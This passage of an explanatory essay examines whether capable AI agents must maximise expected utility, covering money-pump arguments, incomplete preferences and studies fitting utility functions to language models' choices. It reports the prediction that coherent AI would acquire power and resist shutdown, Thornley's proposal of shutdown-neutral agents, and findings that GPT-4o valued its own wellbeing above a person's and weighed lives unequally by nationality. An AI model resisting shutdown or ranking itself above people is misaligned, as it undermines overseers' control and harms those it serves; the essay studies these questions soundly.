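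Even if reward caused the chatbot to agree with users, it might not prefer agreement, since a reward can shape a model's behaviour without becoming its goal. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings record only what users like. To find out what the chatbot prefers, researchers have to offer it options and see whether its choices are consistent.

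## Whether capable agents must act as if they maximise expected utility

Some researchers think we can predict that a capable enough AI system's choices will be consistent before we measure any of them. They reason that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept trades that leave it worse off, and that a capable agent won't do that. They conclude that a capable agent must act as if it maximised expected utility. This is a *coherence argument*, and people have used versions of it since about 2007 to predict how advanced AI will behave. It draws on the theorem von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944.

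### The four axioms

According to the theorem, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences over lotteries by their expected utility if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which now have to hold for lotteries as well as for outcomes. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the other two, which are roughly:

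- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p, and Z otherwise, to one that gives Y with probability p, and Z otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z.

The traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam can have one of two tickets. Both send her to Amsterdam if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, one sends her to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok. Independence requires her to prefer the Cardiff ticket, since the tickets differ only on heads.

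This sounds hard to deny, but many people violate it when money is involved. They prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The lotteries in the later choice just give a one-in-four chance of receiving the options in the earlier choice, and nothing otherwise. No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, preferring the certain £3,000 requires

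u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

while preferring the 20% chance requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying that by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which is the opposite.

The traveller satisfies continuity if she prefers a 90% chance of Cardiff (and Amsterdam otherwise) to Bangkok, but prefers Bangkok to a 50% chance of Cardiff. Someone who refused to accept any risk of death, however small, for the sake of a better holiday would violate it. As long as death has a finite utility, a small enough risk of it must be worth taking to get Cardiff instead of Bangkok. (Most people who claim to refuse all such risks still drive to the airport.)

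The traveller's indifference between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff shows how the axioms produce expected utilities. Suppose we offer her a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Independence lets us replace Bangkok with the lottery she considers equally good, which leaves a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. We can reduce any lottery over the three cities to a chance of Cardiff in this way. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers whichever lottery has the larger one.

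The theorem shows what follows if a person, animal or computer program satisfies the axioms, but not that any of them does. As Thornley points out, it also doesn't mention exploitation or avoidable losses, so a coherence argument needs further premises about them.

### The money pump

This claim usually comes from the money pump argument. The earlier chatbot picks a parrot over a bicycle, a bicycle over a holiday, and a holiday over a parrot. Suppose it starts with the parrot and will pay £1 each time to swap what it has for an option it prefers.

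1. It pays £1 to swap the parrot for the holiday.
2. It pays £1 to swap the holiday for the bicycle.
3. It pays £1 to swap the bicycle for the parrot.

The chatbot now has the parrot it started with and £3 less. If its preferences stay the same, the dealer can repeat the trades until the chatbot runs out of money.

An agent with a utility function can't lose money this way. If we measure its utilities in pounds, it pays £1 for a swap only when the new item is worth at least £1 more to it than the old one. After three such swaps, it would hold something worth at least £3 more to it than the parrot it started with, so it can't end up with that same parrot.

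Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend all four axioms as requirements of rationality, although he accepts that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money-pump argument. The simple pump doesn't fully establish transitivity, because it applies only to cycles in which every preference is strict, as Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Someone might be indifferent between coffee with no sugar and coffee with ten grains, between ten grains and twenty, and so on up to a spoonful, but still prefer no sugar to a spoonful. Her preferences are intransitive, but nothing compels her to accept the swaps that would take her from no sugar to a spoonful. Mongin discusses Gustafsson's attempt to cover these cases by replacing the options with lotteries.

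A more obvious objection is that an agent could foresee the trick. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agent in the standard example behaves as if each choice were its last. If the chatbot considered the whole series of trades, it could keep its parrot.

Planning ahead doesn't always help, however. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that works on agents who reason backwards from the end. Here is one way to build such a pump. We tell the chatbot that it will receive up to three offers and that accepting one ends the game:

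- a parrot for £1, or wait;
- a free bicycle, or wait;
- a free holiday or a free parrot.

At the last offer, the chatbot would take the holiday. Waiting at the middle offer would therefore get it a holiday, so it would take the bicycle, which it prefers. Waiting at the opening offer would then get it a bicycle, and it prefers a parrot to a bicycle even at a cost of £1. So it pays £1 for a parrot it could have had free by waiting at every offer. It could avoid this loss by deciding in advance to wait for the free parrot and sticking to that plan, but then, at the last offer, it would have to turn down a holiday that it prefers to the parrot. Gustafsson also argues against that kind of resoluteness.

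### From avoidable losses to advanced AI

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 that a self-improving system would remove such vulnerabilities and end up maximising expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, later made a similar argument. Thornley reconstructs the general form like this:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies. (A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some way that the agent cares about and worse in none.)
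2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility.

People who accept this argument often predict that such systems will pursue goals, acquire power and resources that help with those goals, and resist being shut down. If the argument worked, we would know something important about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

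The second premise is plausible for obvious losses. If we can see that the chatbot has wasted £3, a much more capable system should be able to see it too. Training also gives the argument some support, because a developer who rewards an agent for how much money it has at the end of a game penalises it for going in circles. Natural selection presumably worked against animals that wandered endlessly between three watering holes in the same way.

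But the second premise concerns losses by the agent's own standards. If an assistant cares about whom it trades with, refusing a profitable trade with an arms dealer is not a loss for it, even if a user thinks the refusal wasteful. We have to know what the agent cares about before we can say that one strategy dominates another.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that describing an agent as acting as if it maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so we can't infer that an agent has a goal from the existence of a utility function.

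For any behaviour, we can construct a utility function that the behaviour maximises. Suppose a robot twitches at random and we know exactly what it will do after any possible history. We define a utility function that gives it one point each time it does that and no points when it does anything else. Over 100 steps the robot scores 100, the maximum, so it maximises this function. We can do the same for the chatbot that paid £3 to get its parrot back, by giving the highest utility to the whole history in which it pays £3 and ends with the same parrot. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any observed behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate the history containing that behaviour above every other.

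This trick works only if the utility function can depend on the whole history. If we care only about what the agent has at the end, the trades are a loss, because it has the same parrot and less money. So a coherence argument needs an extra premise about what the agent values. A defender could say that training makes agents care mainly about outcomes, and that no ordinary training process would produce a preference for circular trades. That may well be true of a system trained to make money, but then the prediction depends largely on facts about its training, and much less on the theorem than it seemed to.

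The *Comment* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Perhaps behaviour is goal-directed when a *simple* utility function explains it. The twitching robot's utility function has to specify the right twitch after every history, whereas "has as much money as possible" explains many trades.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to measure something like this by asking whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions, especially *sparse* ones, which reward only a few states or actions. To score a policy, they divide its probability of arising from such a reward function by its probability of arising from a less goal-directed process, such as picking actions at random. If the two processes are equally common and a classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of having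 come from the reward function, its score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

In simulated environments with ten states and four actions, the best clue to how Xu and Rivera had produced a policy was whether it stayed in one place. Policies that scored as more goal-directed moved around more and reached more states. Xu and Rivera also trained copies of Llama-2-7b on mathematics problems, penalising errors either on one random token in each text or on every token. A classifier could identify which penalty a copy had been trained with from its internal activations, even after training on a different set of problems. But a model that learned from one token at a time needn't have any goal beyond the next token, so the result is weak evidence about whether language models pursue goals.

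### The missing theorem

Thornley challenges the first premise of the coherence argument. He checks the results cited in support of that premise and finds that none of them establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | The four axioms are equivalent to having an expected utility representation | Any connection with losses |
| Savage's theorem | A similar equivalence, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any connection with losses |
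| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another representation of preferences that satisfy certain axioms | Any connection with losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
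| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Thornley also finds that Omohundro's 2007 argument ignores both completeness and continuity. Omohundro assumes that an agent without cyclic preferences must rank all options. But an agent whose only preference is for a new bicycle over an old one has no cycles, and it doesn't rank bicycles against parrots.

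The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument, and a simple case shows its appeal. Suppose an assistant that manages a café spends £50 to save an hour on deliveries but refuses to spend £10 to save an hour on cleaning. If it reversed both decisions, it would save the same amount of time and have £40 more. So an agent that cares only about its total time and money should use the same exchange rate between them everywhere. But this doesn't show that the agent had a settled exchange rate to begin with.

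Some readers object that Thornley's title is misleading, because these are real theorems and are relevant to coherence. They may be right about the title, but that doesn't establish the first premise. The complete class theorem applies only to agents that already have complete and transitive preferences, so it supports the premise only for them. *Let's look for coherence theorems* tries to state the missing claim more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

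An agent whose preferences violate completeness can't be represented as maximising expected utility, and Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness.

### Trading A for B and then for a worse A

The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman agrees that on one natural conception, preferences are obviously sometimes incomplete.

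Thornley uses the term *preferential gap* for having no view on which of two options is better, as opposed to being indifferent between them. You can distinguish the two by slightly improving one option. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, you will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar. Now suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album and can't say which you prefer. An extra dollar with the egg probably won't make you prefer it, though it should if you were indifferent.

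Let A be the egg, A-minus the same egg with a scratch, and B the album. You prefer A to A-minus, but you have a gap between B and each of them. You start with A, and someone offers you B in exchange. You may accept, since you don't prefer A to B. They then offer you A-minus for B, and you may accept again, since you don't prefer B to A-minus. If you accept both trades, you end up with a scratched egg when you could have kept an intact one. This pump comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

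Unlike in the parrot case, your preferences never require you to accept a swap. You can follow a policy that Thornley states roughly as never choosing an option you consider worse than one you turned down earlier. Having turned down A, you refuse A-minus and keep the album. This doesn't go against your preferences, because you don't prefer A-minus to B.

Thornley shows that this holds more generally if the agent knows what trades are coming, can reason backwards from the end, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between C, which is worse than A, and B, which is not. The policy forbids C, but the agent cannot prefer C to B anyway. If it did, then because it prefers A to C, it would by transitivity prefer A to B, which contradicts the assumption that B is not worse than A.

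Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a formal rule. The agent picks a plan that is acceptable to it now and wasn't worse than another currently acceptable plan at any earlier point. He proves that an agent following the rule never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and that this also holds under uncertainty if the agent plans by reasoning backwards. Its preferences needn't be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The parrot chatbot's preferences do contain such a cycle, so the rule won't help it.

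### Does the rule fill the gaps?

The rule helps only if the agent keeps the gaps in its preferences while following it. Thornley hopes to use these gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Roughly, if a system has no preference between being shut down now and later, it has no reason to give anything up to prevent the shutdown. But if the rule gradually made the agent act as if it had complete preferences, this advantage could disappear. Petersen calls this worry *trammelling*.

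He replies with the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat the hay. This doesn't mean that it preferred hay, because it could just as well have gone for the water. He proves that an agent that doesn't know what choices are coming fills no gaps if no new options appear. If new options appear, the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another limits how many gaps it can fill.

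A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". The mule decides at the outset and then acts as if it preferred hay. Similarly, a café assistant with no settled exchange rate between time and money can avoid wasting both by choosing one sensible plan for the whole year. Its decisions that year may then look as if it had used a single exchange rate.

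I think the objection correctly describes the behaviour we would see in such a case, but that behaviour doesn't show that the agent has complete preferences. The assistant could have chosen a different plan that fits a different exchange rate. Slightly improving one of the plans it was considering might not have changed its decision, whereas an agent that was exactly indifferent would have chosen the improved plan.

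### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent should not have gaps in its preferences. If your preferences permit you to swap an intact egg for an album and then the album for a scratched egg, they permit you to end up worse off than you started, even though you knew every offer in advance. He also gives a version of the pump that he thinks compels the agent. It relies on a principle of caution, roughly that an agent should stay out of a situation that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off, even if it could avoid the loss once there.

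That seems too cautious for an agent that can rely on itself. For example, someone who trusts herself not to order a second bottle of wine doesn't need to avoid the restaurant.

A defender of completeness can also question the policy of remembering what you have turned down. Once you hold the album, you can no longer get the intact egg. It may seem arbitrary to refuse to swap the album for the scratched egg because of an option that no longer exists, when you would have been free to make the same swap if someone had given you the album.

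An AI system could follow the policy even if it is arbitrary. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is meant to predict what advanced AI systems will do. Supporting that prediction requires showing that training or self-improvement would favour agents with complete preferences over agents with incomplete preferences that remember their past choices. Complete preferences might be favoured because an agent that has them needs no rule about the past and so is simpler, but we don't know how much that matters in training.

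Giving up completeness also creates problems. Lederman imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. It is unclear whether she should accept a coin toss between these two trades. On average it gives her one more apple and one more orange, which she would like. But she will receive only one of the trades, and she doesn't prefer either to what she has now.

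A common way to model such a consumer is with a set of utility functions, where she prefers one option to another only if it has higher utility under every function in the set. Suppose the set has two functions, one in which an orange is worth three apples and one in which an apple is worth three oranges.

| Option | Orange worth three apples | Apple worth three oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what she has | 0 | 0 |
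| Gain 4 apples, lose 2 oranges | −2 | 10 |
| Gain 4 oranges, lose 2 apples | 10 | −2 |
| Coin toss between the two trades | 4 | 4 |

The functions disagree about each trade but agree that she should accept the coin toss. This model satisfies independence. Lederman finds it more plausible that she shouldn't prefer a lottery when she prefers none of its possible outcomes, and he shows that a consistent theory can include this principle if it gives up independence. So if we allow gaps in preferences, the case for independence is weaker than it looked in the holiday example.

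### Avoiding exploitation without a single utility function

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites critiques by Thornley, Petersen and the philosopher Adam Bales, who also denies that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility. The rule for incomplete preferences illustrates this point. More crudely, an agent that never trades can't lose money by trading, whatever its preferences. A money pump also requires someone to offer the agent trades, so a chatbot that only answers questions about tax forms may have circular preferences about other things without losing money.

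Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. In their view, it is unnecessary because agents can avoid exploitation without it, and insufficient because it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. An agent that consistently prefers more suffering to less, for instance, can satisfy all four axioms. For the same reason, they think the theory is only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a particular task but don't fit any overall utility function. For example, a translation program could rank translations consistently without ranking good translations against clean rivers.

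This works well for translation, but it is harder for an assistant that runs a whole business, because it keeps having to make trade-offs. The café assistant that paid £50 for an hour in one task and refused to pay £10 for an hour in another was coherent within each task. It wasted £40 only because the tasks drew on the same money and time. An agent with broader responsibilities therefore has more to gain from making its decisions consistent with each other, but it still doesn't need preferences about everything.

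### Pressure towards coherence

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a weaker conclusion. Grace replies to Shah that coherence arguments can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, because they can show that some behaviour is more likely. If incoherence leads to losses, an agent that notices them may reform its own preferences. Its designers may also fix it, or its users may replace it with a more coherent competitor. For example, a firm would soon replace a purchasing agent that kept paying £3 to get the firm's own stock back.

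It seems much more plausible that capable agents face pressure towards coherence than that they must be coherent. The strength of that pressure depends on how much an agent loses by being incoherent. It should be strong for an agent that trades all day against people who look for its mistakes, and weak for a chatbot that answers isolated questions.

The pressure also doesn't determine which preferences the agent will end up with. We can break the chatbot's cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences:

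- If it comes to prefer the bicycle to the parrot, its favourite is the bicycle.
- If it comes to prefer the holiday to the bicycle, its favourite is the holiday.
- If it comes to prefer the parrot to the holiday, its favourite is the parrot.

Each change protects the agent equally well from the money pump. The pressure also does not reliably favour caring about outcomes. If customers like an assistant that refuses to lie even when lying would be profitable, the market may favour a coherent commitment to honesty over a coherent pursuit of profit.

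### What would count as evidence in a language model

If capable systems tend towards coherence, we should find fewer cycles in the choices of more capable language models. A single inconsistent answer is weak evidence against this prediction, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. A cycle would be better evidence if it persisted when researchers reworded the questions, reversed the order of the options and repeated each comparison many times. The evidence would be stronger still if the model kept paying to go round the cycle after seeing the whole series of trades, in a task where it was supposed to keep its money.

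Researchers can test independence with pairs like the £3,000 and £4,000 lotteries. A model that switches between them as many people do isn't maximising expected utility over amounts of money, even if its preferences are complete and transitive. The switch violates independence even if the model copied the pattern from human writing. No finite set of questions can refute continuity, because a model that rejects a one-in-a-million risk of death might still accept a one-in-a-billion risk.

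Completeness is harder to test, because forcing a model to choose hides any gaps in its preferences, but the small-improvement test can help. Suppose a model picks a parrot over a bicycle about half the time, and a parrot with a free cage over a parrot alone 90% of the time. If a single utility function with equally noisy comparisons explained its choices, it should also pick the parrot with a cage over the bicycle about 90% of the time. If it does so only 52% of the time, that counts against this explanation and is what we'd expect if its preferences had a gap. It wouldn't prove there is a gap, because two parrots may just be easier to compare than a parrot and a bicycle.

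We can also offer the scratched egg to a model that holds the album, either in a fresh conversation or after it has given up the intact egg in the same conversation. The table shows what different agents would do.

| Agent | Fresh conversation | After giving up the intact egg |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between the intact egg and the album | Refuses | Refuses |
| Has gaps and ignores the past | May accept | May accept |
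| Has gaps and follows the rule | May accept | Refuses |

If a model often accepted the scratched egg in a fresh conversation but reliably refused it after giving up the intact egg, that would be good evidence that capable agents can avoid losses without a utility function. But the rule depends on memory, and many chatbots start each conversation with no record of earlier ones. If the two swaps took place in separate conversations, a model that followed the rule perfectly could still end up with the scratched egg.

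Finally, a model may be coherent for reasons unrelated to money pumps. If a chatbot consistently ranks hundreds of hypothetical outcomes that it will never receive, it has probably never lost anything by ranking them inconsistently. Its consistency would support the prediction that capable models are coherent, but would need another explanation, such as a ranking learned from human writing.

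## Fitting utility functions to language models' stated preferences

If a chatbot ranks outcomes consistently, we should be able to fit a utility function to some of its choices and use it to predict the others. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering*, posted in February 2025 and revised for the NeurIPS conference later that year. They concluded that large language models have coherent preferences, that more capable models have more coherent ones, and that these preferences amount to values. The revised version keeps those conclusions but drops the word "genuine" from the phrase "genuine internal utilities". It also adds a comparison with random answers and a section on limitations.

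### Collecting the preferences

The study's 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues presented two at a time as "observations about the state of the world" and asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer. They asked about each pair ten times in each order. If a model chose the kayak in 17 of the 20 replies, they recorded a probability of 85%.

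Covering all 124,750 pairs would have taken about 2.5 million replies per model, so they used 8,965 pairs, or about 7%. They started with random pairs, fitted rough utilities, and then kept adding pairs, mostly ones whose outcomes had similar utilities and had been compared few times. Pairs with very different utilities, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, add little information because the model's choice is easy to predict. They tested the final utilities on random pairs not used for fitting.

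The paper gives the number of models as 23 in its main text, but lists 33 in its appendix. Five are proprietary (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2), and anyone can download the rest. All date from 2024 or earlier. Where the paper discusses "scale", its charts plot each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rather than its size.

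### The Thurstonian model

If a chatbot chooses the kayak 17 times out of 20, fixed utilities alone can't reproduce its answers, because they would make it choose the same outcome every time. Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian* model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this random utility model, each outcome's utility varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chatbot picks whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion.

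The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the difference between their means, and its variance is the sum of their variances. So the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that a kayak has mean 1, a coffee mug has mean 0, and both have variance 0.5. The combined standard deviation is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the chatbot chooses the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If both variances are 2 instead, the combined standard deviation is 2 and the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

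A program fits the model by adjusting the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities are close to the observed ones. As in the holiday example, the scale is arbitrary.

In the fitted model, the outcome with the higher mean is preferred more than half the time, whatever the variances are. The model therefore can't reproduce a cycle like the one with the parrot, the bicycle and the holiday, so a good fit is evidence that the preferences are transitive.

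It is much weaker evidence of completeness. Earlier we considered a chatbot that picks a parrot with a free cage over a parrot alone 90% of the time, but picks the parrot with the cage over a bicycle only 52% of the time. That pattern suggests a gap in its preferences, yet a Thurstonian model can fit it:

| Outcome | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0 | 0.005 |
| Parrot with cage | 0.13 | 0.005 |
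| Bicycle | 0.07 | 1 |

The combined standard deviation for the two parrots is 0.1, so the probability of choosing the parrot with the cage is Φ(1.3), or 90%. Against the bicycle, the combined standard deviation is about 1, so the probability of choosing the parrot is 52% with the cage and 47% without it. A gap in preferences and a very noisy opinion of bicycles can be indistinguishable under this model.

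### How consistent the answers were

The revised paper compares GPT-4o with a baseline that answers every question by tossing a coin.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Unseen pairs predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

Confidence is the share of the 20 replies in which the model chose its more frequent pick. Random choices would average above 50%, because 20 of them usually don't split evenly. A prediction is correct if the outcome with the higher fitted utility is the one the model chose more often.

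The rates in the last row are converted from the logarithms that Mazeika and colleagues report, using the base 10 shown on their chart. They also write that the rate of cycles drops below 1% for the largest models, but GPT-4o's figure doesn't match that. Perhaps another model did better, but it seems safer to say only that cycles were rare.

All three measures improved with MMLU scores, which had a correlation of 0.76 with predictive accuracy, 0.87 with confidence and −0.79 with the frequency of cycles. Mazeika and colleagues interpret higher confidence as growing completeness, but confidence measures how decisive a model is. An agent that is exactly indifferent between two outcomes has a complete preference about them, yet its confidence would be only 50%.

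The trend may also arise because weaker models are worse at answering questions. If a small model often misreads the options or loses track of which is "A", its answers will be noisy even if it represents a coherent ranking internally. It is hard to tell from the study whether models acquire preferences as they become more capable or just get better at expressing them.

The test pairs were drawn at random from varied outcomes, so many of them were easy, and 92% accuracy on them does not mean that we know 92% of what a model prefers. A model that had learned only that money is good and disasters are bad would be fairly predictable. We would learn more from the accuracy on pairs that people find hard.

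*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to a newer model, GPT-5.1, and a narrower subject. A panel of experts first settled on 48 principles for using AI in teaching. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that followed it, one neutral and one that broke it. For instance, an AI tutor might show several examples and let the learner find the pattern, or state the rule straight away. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of scenarios ten times each. Only 0.22% of the sampled triples contained a cycle, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of GPT-5.1's choices.

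Some of this consistency comes from the design. About two thirds of the pairs compare different kinds of scenario, such as one that follows a principle and one that breaks it. Suppose a model always prefers following a principle to neutrality, and neutrality to breaking it, but chooses at random between scenarios of the same kind. The right utilities would predict about 84% of its choices, and about 2.7% of triples would contain cycles. GPT-5.1's choices were more predictable than that and produced fewer cycles, so it probably ranked the principles themselves with some consistency.

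GPT-5.1's ranking didn't always match the experts', though. The model favoured emotionally responsive tutoring, while the experts were divided over whether AI should have that role. When they chose how AI should respond to a stressed learner, only 5.9% wanted it to give emotional support directly. The others preferred referring the learner to a person, or thought it depended on the context. A model can therefore have a coherent ranking that favours one side of a question on which experts disagree.

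### Lotteries

Expected utility maximisation requires more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, as the holiday example showed. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the comparisons and fitted utilities to them too. The error for each lottery is the difference between its fitted utility and its expected utility. The average error was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.87), but it was above zero in every model.

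Utility is usually measured from choices between lotteries, which is how we gave the traveller's Bangkok outcome a utility of 0.75. Here the spacing between utilities comes from how often a model picks one outcome over another when asked repeatedly. The test is whether the same spacing also explains the model's choices between lotteries. An agent could satisfy all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still fail, because the axioms don't connect those frequencies to choices between lotteries.

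The agreement is interesting, but some of it is easy to achieve. Anyone sensible will rank an even chance of $100 between $100 and nothing, which already limits the error. The test of independence with the £3,000 and £4,000 lotteries would be harder to pass.

In other lotteries, the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, its utility for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of its utilities for victories by the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. More capable models also came closer to this average, which Mazeika and colleagues see as a sign that their utilities incorporate deeper reasoning about the world. But a model that liked the party about as much as its typical candidate would also come close, without working out the candidates' chances.

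### Means, ends and delays

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as a means to others. In one of 20 small scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving if he works hard, and a 20% chance of promotion if he doesn't. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2.

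The utilities of more capable models fitted this pattern better, with a correlation of −0.56 between MMLU score and error. When Mazeika and colleagues used unrealistic probabilities instead, with hard work making promotion less likely, the fit was much worse and did not improve with capability. The models' utilities therefore match how promotions usually work.

This doesn't quite show that models value hard work because of what it leads to. People tend to write approvingly about hard workers whether or not they get promoted, and a model could have picked up that approval. A better test would use an unpleasant means to a good end, such as a root canal that prevents months of toothache. If a model gave the root canal a high utility only when it prevented the toothache, we could be more confident that the model valued it for its effect.

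The results on delay fit less well with the idea that models become more rational as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to 60 months later, and calculated how quickly the value of money fell as the delay grew. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. People tend to discount this way too, and the hyperbolic curve fitted more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that these models give considerable weight to the future.

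A hyperbolic discounter can also change its mind only because time has passed. Suppose it values a sum that arrives in n months at the face value divided by (1 + 0.2n). It then prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, which is worth only about $917 to it. But it prefers $1,100 in thirteen months, worth about $306, to $1,000 in twelve months, worth about $294. A year later, when the $1,000 is available immediately, it will prefer the $1,000. Someone could charge it a small fee for each switch. An agent that discounts at a constant monthly rate never reverses its choice in this way. If more capable models really are more hyperbolic, their choices at different times are becoming less coherent, even if their choices at any one moment are consistent.

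### Open questions

Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models questions that they answered freely instead of by picking a letter, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. They separately fitted each model's utilities for saving the paintings, then checked whether the one it named had the highest utility. Across questions of this kind, the most capable models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time.

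We need to know the number of options to judge the 60% figure, which would hardly beat guessing with two paintings but would far exceed it with fifty. A model might also name the most famous painting however the question is asked. The result does show that the utilities predict more than single-letter answers. However, the answers are still about a hypothetical fire, so we need separate evidence of what models do when carrying out a task.

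### Finding the utilities inside the network

A language model might work like the holiday program that stored a number for each city, or like the one that stored an answer for each pair. To investigate this, Mazeika and colleagues gave the model one outcome at a time, such as a parrot, and trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility.

The probe's predictions of the model's preferences were near chance for Llama-3.2-1B, but for Llama-3.3-70B they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to its choices. The probe reads the activations for one outcome before there is anything to compare it with, so the larger model's activations already indicate roughly where that outcome ranks. This is good evidence that the larger model does not store a separate preference for every pair of outcomes.

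But, as with the truth probes, this doesn't show that the network uses the information when it answers. A model that has read a lot about people's hopes and fears may just represent how desirable most people would find each option. Researchers could test this by altering the activations along the direction the probe found and seeing whether the model's choices change. They could also check whether a probe works just as well for the preferences of somebody the model is only imitating.

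Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more similar as their MMLU scores rose, even when different companies had built them. They suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping text, which gives a reason to suspect that the preferences come from human writing. Preferences learned this way can still affect what a model does.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

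The most widely discussed result concerns *exchange rates*, which compare how much a model values quantities of different things. From GPT-4o's choices about saving people from terminal illness, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also reported that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They call these findings morally concerning and note that the same model may deny such a ranking when asked directly.

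The calculation starts with ordinary Thurstonian utilities for outcomes such as saving 10 or 1,000 people from a given country. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues then fit a curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives, a measures how much the number matters, and b is the utility of saving one person. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. They dropped cases where the curve fitted badly.

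Suppose that a is the same for both countries. Saving N people in the United States is as good as saving M in Japan when

a ln(N) + b(US) = a ln(M) + b(Japan)

Rearranging gives

N/M = exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a)

For a rate of ten to one, the gap in *b* has to be *a* × ln(10), or about 2.3 when *a* is 1. A smaller *a* requires a smaller gap. The table shows how often a model with each value of *a* would choose to save 1,000 Japanese people over 1,000 Americans if every outcome had variance 0.5.

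| a | Gap in b needed for ten to one | Chance of choosing Japan with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 87% |
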